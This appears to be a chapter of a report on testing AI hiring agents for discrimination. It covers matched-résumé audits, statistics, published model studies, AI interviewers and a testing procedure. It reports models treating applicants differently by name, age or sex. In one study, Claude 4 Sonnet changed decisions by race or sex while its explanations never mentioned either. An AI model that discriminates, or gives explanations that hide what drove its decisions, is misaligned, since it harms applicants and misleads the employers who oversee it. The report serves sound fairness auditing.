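AI agents could make it either more or less common for the same applicant to be rejected by many employers. Recruiting agents from competing vendors may run on the same underlying language model, and Bommasani and colleagues note that shared components can make separate systems reject the same people. Different instructions and some randomness between runs would make such shared rejections less common. Measuring the net effect would require records that track applicants across employers, which probably only vendors and the companies that run large application platforms have.

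## Testing a model with matched résumés

An employer that is still choosing a hiring agent has no applicants to count, so it cannot calculate an impact ratio. It can instead run a matched-résumé test, which gives the agent résumés that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the agent keeps advancing Emily and rejecting Lakisha, it is responding to the name. Economists devised the method to study human recruiters, and researchers have since tried it on dozens of language models, with conflicting results about which groups the models favour. A model that ignores names can still have a severe adverse impact.

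### From employers to language models

In the best-known early experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* recounts. The callback rates were roughly 9.7 and 6.5 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

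Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, with 83,000 applications. This is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The effect varied widely between companies.

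A company would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so field experiments compare averages over many applications. A language model retains nothing from the first version in a new session, so an auditor can get a decision on the same résumé under each name. The auditor can repeat this for thousands of résumés at little cost.

### How a test works

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* adapted the design of Kline and his co-authors. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of invented applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in first and last name. Acting as a hiring manager, each model received one applicant at a time and output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

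A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. With only a few names, a tester could mistake a response to social class for a response to race. A large pool of names reduces this risk, but it cannot remove an association that most of a group's names share. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, and put none of them on more than 12 résumés.

A model may also fail to identify the group that a profile is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify applicants' groups from profiles that included affiliations as well as names. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5 per cent of answers, but Native American applicants in only 48 per cent and White applicants in 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a test finds no difference for Native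 American applicants, the reason may be that the model did not identify them as Native American.

Studies also differ in the outcome they record. A yes-or-no answer is closest to a real selection. Other studies ask the model to choose between two applicants, give a score, estimate a salary or write a summary. Someone still has to work out how a lower salary estimate or a less enthusiastic summary would affect who gets hired.

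With yes-or-no answers, the analysis rests on the pairs that the model splits. If it accepts or rejects both applicants in a pair, the name made no difference. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so

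χ² = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The two-proportion z-test would treat the two groups as unrelated applicants and usually need many more résumés to detect the same gap.

The same gap in percentage points produces a lower impact ratio when the model selects fewer applicants. If a model selects 50 per cent of White-named applicants and 48 per cent of Black-named ones, the ratio is 0.96. If it selects 5 and 3 per cent, the ratio is 0.60. An employer should therefore run the test at about the selection rate it expects to use, because a gap that looks harmless in a first sort could be serious in a shortlist.

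### Which groups recent models favour

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and it favoured men by 1.92 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the bias reversed in later models. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

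The paper suggests that the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. It did not test this, and only one of its models is from the older generation. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) came closer to testing it by comparing ten openly available models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two applicants for a job, and the researchers varied the name and graduation year of one applicant. They ran every version 20 times and reversed the order of the applicants in half of the runs.

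The post-trained models tended to prefer Black and female applicants. But without two of the models, the average shift towards Black applicants was close to zero, so the results are weak evidence that post-training reversed racial bias in all the models.

The results on age were more consistent. Every post-trained model preferred applicants under 35 to those over 45, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training increased the penalty for older applicants in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Bone and colleagues found that 20.1 per cent of the older versions were usually passed over by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Part of this may not concern age itself, because the older applicant has the same skills and jobs as the younger one after twenty more years, which a recruiter might also hold against them. Still, an employer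 that tests only for race and sex would miss the largest and most consistent effect in the study.

Keita and colleagues found that men did better on a different measure, estimated salary. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

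The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), a paper by two employees of the recruitment company Recruit, tested six small models that anyone can download. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to an applicant. Women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85 for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", while women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11 for those with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

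Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as competitive wording penalizing women. It would be equally consistent with the figures to say that men and women fare almost the same under competitive wording and women fare better under cooperative wording. Their results on race also need careful interpretation. For each job, they wrote one advertisement that stressed equal opportunity and another that stressed cultural fit and tradition.

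| Applicant's stated group | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Cultural-fit wording lowered the average score by 2.20 points for Black applicants and 1.00 for White applicants, though White applicants had the lowest average with both wordings. A model that treats names alike under one job advertisement may therefore treat them differently under another. The profiles stated race explicitly, which few real résumés do, and the models judged whether a job suited the applicant rather than whether to reject anyone.

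### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

An obvious response to a bad result is to tell the agent not to discriminate. Early studies found that this worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated two of those tests and got the same result. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

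They then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gaps returned even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in place. With Meta's description, one model's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

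Other changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap seen with Meta's description disappeared. It came back when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but it never mentioned race or sex in its explanations. An employer therefore can't rely on an agent's notes to find out whether names influence its decisions.

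Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that distinguish Black from White applicants and male from female applicants, then set each pattern to the midpoint between the two groups for every applicant. Gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot apply it.

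The experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier on 111 information technology résumés and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Marks works for Anthropic, which makes one of the models. But Keita and colleagues found something similar. In some runs they described the model as a senior HR expert with formal ethics or fairness training, and the salary gap in favour of men persisted in all five models.

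### Earlier audits and the sources of disagreement

The first audits of language models, in 2023 and 2024, reached conflicting results. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable bias by race or sex. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that match résumés to jobs by comparing numerical representations of their text, and found that the models favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) reported bias against women, and Wang and colleagues (2024) reported bias against men. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) tested models on applications for teaching jobs. Keita and colleagues summarise that study's result as moderate disparities by race and sex, while a later paper from the recruitment software company Eightfold summarises it as insignificant differences.

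Much of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the systems, since both the models and the prompts changed. An and colleagues (2024) asked models to write hiring emails and found that acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request.

The result also depends on which outcome is tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points when *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked it for a yes or no. Keita and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model on résumés that were identical except for gendered names, honorifics and pronouns, and its salary estimates were $1,208 higher for men. The two studies may have used different versions, but a single model could easily favour women for interviews and still give them lower salary figures, as some human employers do.

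The position of the cut-off is another cause, because swapping a name can change a yes-or-no answer only for an applicant close to it. If nearly all the test résumés are clearly good enough, the model will accept both versions and appear neutral. Telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent moves the cut-off to a different group of applicants, which may be part of the reason Karvonen and Marks saw gaps return.

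For an employer, a test of its own configuration will usually be better evidence than any of these published figures.

### What a name swap cannot detect

A matched-résumé test detects different treatment of identical applicants. It cannot reveal the adverse impact of a neutral criterion.

Suppose an agent ignores names but rejects anyone with a career gap. Of the 100 women and 100 men who apply, 40 women and 10 men have gaps. The agent advances half of the rest.

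| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected for a career gap | 40 | 10 |
| Remaining | 60 | 90 |
| Advanced | 30 | 45 |

The impact ratio is 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor then tests each résumé under a woman's name and a man's name. The agent rejects a résumé with a gap under both names, and a résumé without one also gets the same decision under both. No pair gets different decisions, so b and c are both zero, however many résumés the auditor tests.

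The auditor can learn more by changing the criterion instead of the name. Running each résumé with and without a career gap would show that a gap lowers the chance of advancing from 50 per cent to zero. If the employer knows from past applicants how common gaps are among women and men, it can predict the ratio of 0.67 before the agent screens anyone. If a gap only reduced the chance from 50 to 30 per cent, the same calculation would predict that 42 of the women and 48 of the men advance, a ratio of 0.88. However, the auditor has to suspect career gaps before testing for them, and an agent that writes its own criteria may use others that nobody thought to vary.

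Keita and colleagues show how much a name swap can miss even when the qualifications are identical. Their male and female résumés also differed in self-description, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they separated the effect of these words from that of the name, honorific and pronouns. The male-coded words raised salary estimates in every model. The name, honorific and pronouns explained 59 per cent of the salary gap for DeepSeek, 36 per cent for Llama and 32 per cent for Mistral when the model played an ordinary recruiter. They had no detectable effect for GPT-4o-mini, so a test that swapped only these details would have cleared that model even though the wording affected its estimates. How much this matters for real applicants depends on whether men and women describe themselves so differently. Keita and colleagues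 also did not check their word lists with human readers.

Removing names from applications doesn't solve the problem either. The agent will then pass any test that changes only the name, but it may infer race from something else. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the internal correction for race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

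The clearest evidence from real applicants comes from a vendor testing its own product against competitors. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eightfold employees, compares the company's matching model, Match Score, with nine language models. Each model scored about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, with names and other personal details removed. Anyone at or above a model's median score counted as selected. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the language models and was 0.957 for Match Score.

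The models received no names, so names cannot have caused these disparities. They could come from qualifications, proxies such as colleges, or the way the models weigh experience. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.77, for Native American candidates compared with Asian candidates. The ratio for White candidates was only 0.90, so the result does not fit a simple preference for White applicants.

Eightfold had an interest in the outcome. Anzenberg and colleagues chose the data, the prompt and the cut-off, and gave the language models no examples to learn from, while Match Score had trained on hiring data. They also measured accuracy by which candidates had reached an interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, the comparison would favour Match Score. Although the figures should not guide a purchase, they show that impact ratios can fall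 well below 0.8 with names removed. *PopResume* tries to separate the legitimate causes of such a disparity from the illegitimate ones.

### Models that pass a test and discriminate in use

A test can also fail because it measures the wrong thing or is run under the wrong conditions. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators ask for fairness tests without specifying them, so developers can find a test that their system passes, deliberately or not. They call this "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) and illustrate it with four case studies. Only one is about hiring, but a hiring agent could have the problems described in all four.

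In the hiring case, a language model summarises résumés and a manager decides from the summaries whom to interview. Zollo and colleagues created 250 résumés for a social worker's job and put a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name on each in turn. Five small models wrote the summaries. For every model, the summaries scored nearly the same across the four groups on a common measure of quality, which counts overlap with a reference text. Llama-2-7B scored best, so a developer could have chosen it and reported that it was fair.

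Another language model then played the manager. When it used Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White applicants at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés. With another model's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points. The bias fell considerably when Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries without seeing the names and only the manager saw the names, so the summaries were the main source of the bias.

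Zollo and colleagues recommend measuring features that could influence a manager, such as the summary's tone, its length and whether it mentions reliability. The fairer model did better on these measures. Their evidence is limited, since the manager was simulated and 5 points is about a dozen of the 250 résumés. Whatever the exact figure, a quality score can be equal across groups while the summaries leave out different things.

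In Zollo and colleagues' second case study, one language model tries to provoke another into making offensive statements about women. The researchers compared four chatbots, using seven models as attackers. Llama3-8B looked worst overall but best when Mistral-7B was the attacker. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several attackers and publishing the details. An employer choosing a vendor's agent has a similar reason to ask which prompts and names the vendor tried, and whether it reported all of them.

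Third, a model's apparent bias can change during a conversation. One model seemed less discriminatory than another when each received a single hostile question, but more discriminatory after a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or medicine. Most résumé tests also stop after one exchange, although a recruiter may have many with an agent. *AgentFairBench* is a partial exception because it tests agents that act in several steps.

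The last case study shows that users can make a developer's test results unreliable by changing a model's settings. Raising the setting that controls how closely an image generator follows the request made its images of Latina women much more sexualised, with little change for other women. Zollo and colleagues propose that developers look for risky settings and recommend safe ranges. A manager who rewrites a hiring agent's instructions can also make the developer's test results unreliable.

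In *Bias in the Tails*, a much larger study of summaries, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million from four models, changing only the applicant's name. They ran each version twice to measure ordinary variation. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the same version did. The facts stayed largely stable, and most of the variation was in the sentence that judged how well the applicant suited the job. When a language model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the name changed some decisions in each direction without consistently helping one group, a problem that group averages can miss altogether.

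McNemar's b and c can both be large and still cancel out. A model that splits 500 pairs each way has the same gap of zero as one that splits five each way, but in the first case a thousand outcomes changed with the name. An auditor should therefore report the number of split pairs as well as the gap, and compare that number with how many pairs split when both applicants have the same name. The changes that Nghiem and colleagues found would probably not support a disparate-impact claim, because no group fares worse overall, but they would matter to an applicant who lost an interview because of her name.

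### Auditing each real decision

Matched-résumé tests use invented applicants, and impact ratios describe whole groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes applying the matched-résumé idea to every real decision. The auditor lists the details that should not matter, such as sex, race and close proxies for them, and resets these to the values of the favoured group. The system then scores the applicant again, and the auditor calculates

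shift = original score − score with the protected details reset.

Suppose the cut-off is 70. A woman scores 66, but 73 when her protected details are reset. Her shift is −7 and the decision changes, so the audit flags the decision for human review. Another woman scores 40, but 52 after the reset. Her shift is −12, but the system would have rejected her either way, so the audit doesn't flag the decision. Barach found that an earlier version of the method, which measured how much of a score came from protected details, was worse than chance at finding changed decisions because it ignored how far the score was from the cut-off.

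Barach tested the method on two public datasets, one of census incomes and one of criminal risk assessments, neither of which contains hiring decisions. On the census data, the 5 per cent of decisions that the method ranked highest covered 55 per cent of the people whom the protected details had harmed, compared with 6 per cent when cases were chosen by group membership. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose outcome changes when the details are reset, and the method ranks people by the effect of that same reset.

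The harder problem is that the result depends on how the employer classifies details such as a career gap. If the employer lists a gap as a legitimate consideration, no woman's score changes after the reset and the audit flags nobody, but if it lists a gap as a proxy for sex, the audit flags every woman who missed an interview because of the gap. The method cannot determine which classification is right, because that depends on whether unbroken employment matters for the job. Barach's procedure also reports selection rates, so the ratio of 0.67 would still appear in the group figures. In the experiments, correcting the flagged decisions improved the ratio of selection rates considerably, but not enough to reach the legal threshold, because the details treated as legitimate were correlated with the protected ones.

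Barach's method needs only two scores per applicant when the model is fixed and its inputs are separate fields. A hiring agent reads prose, so the auditor would have to find and rewrite every clue to sex or race without changing the qualifications. If the agent compares applicants and picks ten, changing one résumé can also change how it rates the others. If its answers vary at random, a changed decision may not be due to the edit, so the auditor would have to run both versions many times for each applicant.

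## Testing agents that act in several steps and vary from run to run

An agent hiring a warehouse supervisor may search for candidates, open some of their profiles, send them questions, interview them, rank the rest and write to the people it picks. A matched-résumé test usually covers only one of these steps. The agent may also decide differently when it runs again on the same files. If it advances a man and rejects a woman with an identical résumé, a single run cannot show whether her sex affected the decision.

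### Where a disparity can enter

The agent's search terms determine who gets considered. A search for "continuous warehouse management experience" leaves out people with career gaps before anyone has compared their qualifications with the job requirements. The order of the results matters too, since an agent that opens only the first 30 profiles misses everyone ranked lower. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* found that minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results for many queries. It also found that, over several days, candidates from some groups stayed in the results longer than candidates from others.

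After opening a profile, the agent writes notes that its later steps rely on. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025) found that model-written summaries differed meaningfully between racial groups nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for gender. The agent might then ask one group for more proof of experience than another, or close an application because no reply came by the evening, which would hurt people who work late shifts. At the end, the agent can lose a candidate it ranked highly if its invitation arrives two days late.

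Selection rates at each step show where women drop out, but not always why. Women may rank poorly because the agent wrote less enthusiastic notes about them earlier. To find the source, an auditor can replay a logged run, changing the name from a chosen step onwards and keeping everything before it fixed. Suppose that using women's names instead of men's throughout the process lowers the share of applicants shortlisted from 30 to 24 per cent. If the auditor changes the names only after the agent has written its notes, and also replaces any names in those notes, the share falls only to 29 per cent. Most of the gap therefore arises when the agent writes the notes or earlier.

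### Why repeated runs differ

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but its answers can still vary. *AgentFairBench* reports that three identical requests to a model at temperature zero produced two different decisions. Computers process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently from one batch to the next, which is enough to change an answer. An agent that acts in several steps has further sources of variation, because search results change and a small difference in an early note can alter everything the agent does afterwards.

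Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much variation between runs changes a shortlist. They had four models score 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, seven times each, and averaged the seven scores to find the top five candidates for each job. They then checked how many of those five were missing from the top five in a single run. In a separate test, they added one line to a CV, giving a name or a stated sex, ethnicity or region of origin, and counted how many top-five candidates dropped out.

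| Model | Missing from the top five in a single run | Dropped out after the added line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

The two GPT models showed no statistically significant effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks, but Ul Haq and colleagues point out that this much noise could hide a bias. The table's two columns are not quite comparable, because a new run rescores every candidate while the added-line test rescores only one. That may be why Sol's shortlists changed less after the added line than after an ordinary rerun. A better baseline would rescore one unchanged CV at a time.

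JEV and Laya are decision models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. JEV was consistent enough to reveal small biases, of at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. It identified suitable candidates about as well as the GPT models, although none of the three did this very well. Laya gave identical answers every time, but the added line removed many candidates from its shortlists, and it identified suitable ones little better than chance. An employer therefore can't treat repeatability as evidence of fairness or accuracy.

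Random variation between runs affects some applicants much more than others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran JEV five times on a set of marking decisions unrelated to hiring. About 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these were close to the dividing line. A hiring agent probably behaves similarly, rejecting a weak applicant on every run but offering a borderline one an interview on only some runs.

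### Comparing a spread with the right amount of noise

*AgentFairBench* proves that, with more than two groups, an auditor will exaggerate bias by measuring noise from two runs of the same résumé and then checking whether the gap between groups is larger. An earlier draft of the paper contained the same error.

Suppose an agent scores résumés out of 100, has no bias, and gives scores that vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, two runs on the same résumé will differ on average by

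1.128 × 5 = 5.64 points.

Now the auditor puts six names on the résumé, one for each group, and runs each version once. The average gap between the highest and the lowest of the six scores is

2.534 × 5 = 12.67 points.

The multipliers 1.128 and 2.534 are standard constants for the range of two and of six random draws. Six draws have more chances than two to include an unusually high score and an unusually low one. The naive comparison therefore gives

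12.67 ÷ 5.64 = 2.25,

which looks like a disparity more than twice the size of the noise, although the names had no effect. With three groups the false ratio is 1.50, and with ten it is 2.73.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If an unbiased agent advances each version of a résumé with a probability of 10 per cent, two runs disagree 18 per cent of the time. The chance that six runs are not unanimous is

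1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 0.47,

or 2.6 times as high. An auditor who reports that "the decision changed with the name for 47 per cent of candidates" may have found nothing but noise.

To correct the error, the auditor compares the gap across six groups with the gap across six runs of an unchanged résumé. In *AgentFairBench*'s data, the naive method put 32 of 40 results above the noise level, and the corrected method put 10 above it.

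Even a correct comparison of spreads can miss a small bias that always runs in the same direction. *AgentFairBench* therefore adds a randomisation test. For each résumé, the auditor shuffles the six group labels among the six scores, then recalculates each group's average across all the résumés and the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 shuffles, the auditor can see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. If one group scores 2 points lower on nearly every résumé, shuffling breaks up that pattern, so the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps, even when the noise on each résumé is much larger than 2 points.

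### What AgentFairBench found

*AgentFairBench* covers hiring, lending and medical triage. The hiring part has 24 invented candidate profiles, which are clearly strong, borderline or clearly weak. Each appears under six names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decides whether to advance the candidate and gives a score out of 100. The developers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

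They varied the instructions to represent increasing agency. In the simplest condition, the model decides directly. In three others, it reasons step by step, plays both an advocate and a sceptic who must agree, or may request one more piece of information. A control condition uses a prompt as long as the step-by-step one but without the instruction to reason. They tested only Haiku and Llama under all five conditions.

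After correction for multiple tests, the randomisation test showed a consistent group effect in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and condition, all of them in hiring.

| Model and condition | Corrected p-value | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama, direct | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, advocate and sceptic | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, advocate and sceptic | 0.042 | 0.88 |

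In each of the four, the names suggesting White men scored lowest on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points. Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of the profiles with White men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77 and the only one below 0.8 in the study. These results agree in direction with *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which most recent models favoured Black names and women. But Haiku gave its lowest scores to Black men's names when it reasoned step by step. The 4.5-point gap between its highest and lowest groups was the largest in the study, although it was not significant after the correction.

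Disparities did not grow steadily as the instructions called for more agency. The models also did not request extra information significantly more often for one group than another. In hiring, Haiku requested it for 8 to 17 per cent of the profiles, depending on the group, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

These results provide little evidence about agents that act in several steps. Every condition is a single request to a model, so one model writes both the advocate's and the sceptic's parts. When the model's output included a request for information, the model received none and still produced a decision. The hiring test would almost certainly have detected a large effect, equal to 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but had only a 66 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.5. With five names per group, an effect of particular names could also be mistaken for an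 effect of race or sex.

### Several agents deciding together

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a working hiring process. They simulated hiring committees in which models played a technical lead, a colleague and a recruiter, who passed some candidates on to three simulated executives. The members assessed each candidate separately and debated when their votes differed. The researchers gave the committees versions of real CVs that differed in details such as name, age, university or career gap, and logged 311,494 decision records.

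Final hiring rates were often fairly even, but the earlier steps were less even. Committee members wrote more suspicious assessments of CVs with a career gap and more often asked for sceptical checks on them. Identity cues also led to unequal requests for checks. Nobody carried out the checks, so they could not stop a candidate from getting the job. With a real employer they might, by delaying an offer or leading the candidate to give up.

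Zhao and colleagues report that unfairness in the process was 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong as unfairness in outcomes. I would not rely on that ratio, because it compares indices made from different measures, such as suspicious wording and hiring rates. The individual findings are more useful and suggest that an employer should compare how many checks an agent requests for each group, even if its impact ratio looks acceptable.

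Other multi-agent studies use tasks outside hiring. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) measured bias as the difference in accuracy between groups. In one example, the models each had a difference of 0.115 or less on their own, but together they had a difference above 0.13. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that agents develop a shared bias once they conform to one another strongly enough, and that mixing different agents reduces this bias.

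In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and tracked the effect on the other agents. Decisions changed most when the agents worked in a chain, each passing its answer to the next, and less when all of them could see each other's answers. The tasks were predicting income, reoffending and hospital readmission rather than hiring, but many recruiting products pass candidates from search to screening to ranking in the same kind of chain. Testing each component separately would therefore risk missing bias that one component passes to the next.

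### AI interviewers

The best field evidence concerns a single step, the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the human interviewers and adapted its follow-up questions to each applicant's answers. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

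Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 per cent received offers, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a human. In a survey, 3.30 per cent of the AI group and 5.98 per cent of the human group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender. The difference is statistically significant but rests on 84 people, and it measures what applicants felt, not whom the firm hired. An adverse impact test would compare the offer rates of men and women under each interviewer, which should be easy because the data include applicants' gender.

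Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision adds that the AI interviews were more consistent than the human ones while still responding to each applicant. That helps testing, because less variation makes a real difference easier to detect. But in the original study, the voice agent had technical failures in 7 per cent of its interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants refused to continue talking to it. If either happens more often in one group, the interview has an adverse impact before anyone judges the answers.

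Dropout was much higher in two experiments reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). About 75 per cent of the people invited to an adaptive AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes did not complete it. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who dropped out, but this does not rule out adverse impact. If equal numbers of men and women are invited, and 28 per cent of the men and 22 per cent of the women finish, the impact ratio is 0.79. Sex still explains only about 0.5 per cent of the variation, because most people of both sexes drop out. Two members of the research team work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

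Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, did find a difference between men and women. They randomly assigned more than 3,000 US applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to no interview. Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions with no interviewer present, cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, while live online interviews cut it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Since about 40 per cent of applicants completed one, this implies an impact ratio of very roughly 0.88.

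At the scoring step, however, a commercial AI tool gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than human recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. An employer that counted only completed interviews would see women's gain in the scoring but miss their loss at the previous step. It should calculate the ratio both with and without the people who dropped out, whether or not their withdrawal counts as voluntary under the law.

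No published study appears to have tracked real applicants through a hiring agent's search, questions, interview and ranking and reported selection rates by group at each step. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 selected works on AI recruitment and finds none establishing that a system could safely make the final employment decision. The employer's own records are therefore the main evidence on a complete agent.

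### Annual audits and pinned versions

An annual audit, such as the one New York City requires, can be out of date within months if the agent changes. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. Three language models judged the same résumés and disagreed about the final verdict on 39 per cent of them.

A vendor can reply that customers may pin the version, which means using one dated release of the model until they choose to change it. This is a good answer for the model itself, but pinning requires care because many services also offer an alias, such as "latest", that switches to a new release automatically. Rao and Callison-Burch used such an alias and did not record which version answered in their main runs, although a separate check that day found only one version. *AgentFairBench* recorded only the general model name for its August runs on the hosted models.

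A pinned model can still face a different pool of applicants, a changed search service or new instructions from a manager, and its results vary as much from run to run as before. An annual audit is reasonable for an agent that stays fixed. For other agents, the audit should name the configuration it covers and lapse when that configuration changes substantially. Pinning the model then lets the employer decide when to pay for the next audit.

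### A testing procedure

Before using an agent, the employer should run a matched-résumé test with repeats. *AgentFairBench* recommends 36 profiles and three runs of each version. With six groups that makes

36 × 6 × 3 = 648 runs.

This gives about a 97 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the noise, such as 2.5 points when the standard deviation is 5. Each version needs at least two runs, because noise can't be measured from one. Each run should go through the whole process, with stored search results and scripted candidate replies so that every version meets the same conditions.

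The employer should also rerun the agent on several complete past vacancies to see how much the shortlists vary. Seven runs, the number Ul Haq and colleagues used, is a sensible start.

Once the agent is in use, the employer should log the details it needs to compare groups at every step.

| Step | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Search | Share of the returned profiles that the agent opens |
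| Notes | Share with a criticism or a request for further checks |
| Follow-up questions | Number of questions, time allowed and share who reply |
| Interview | Share who start, finish, refuse or suffer a technical fault |
| Ranking | Share in the top ten, and how often that changes on a rerun |
| Messages | Share contacted and how long they waited |

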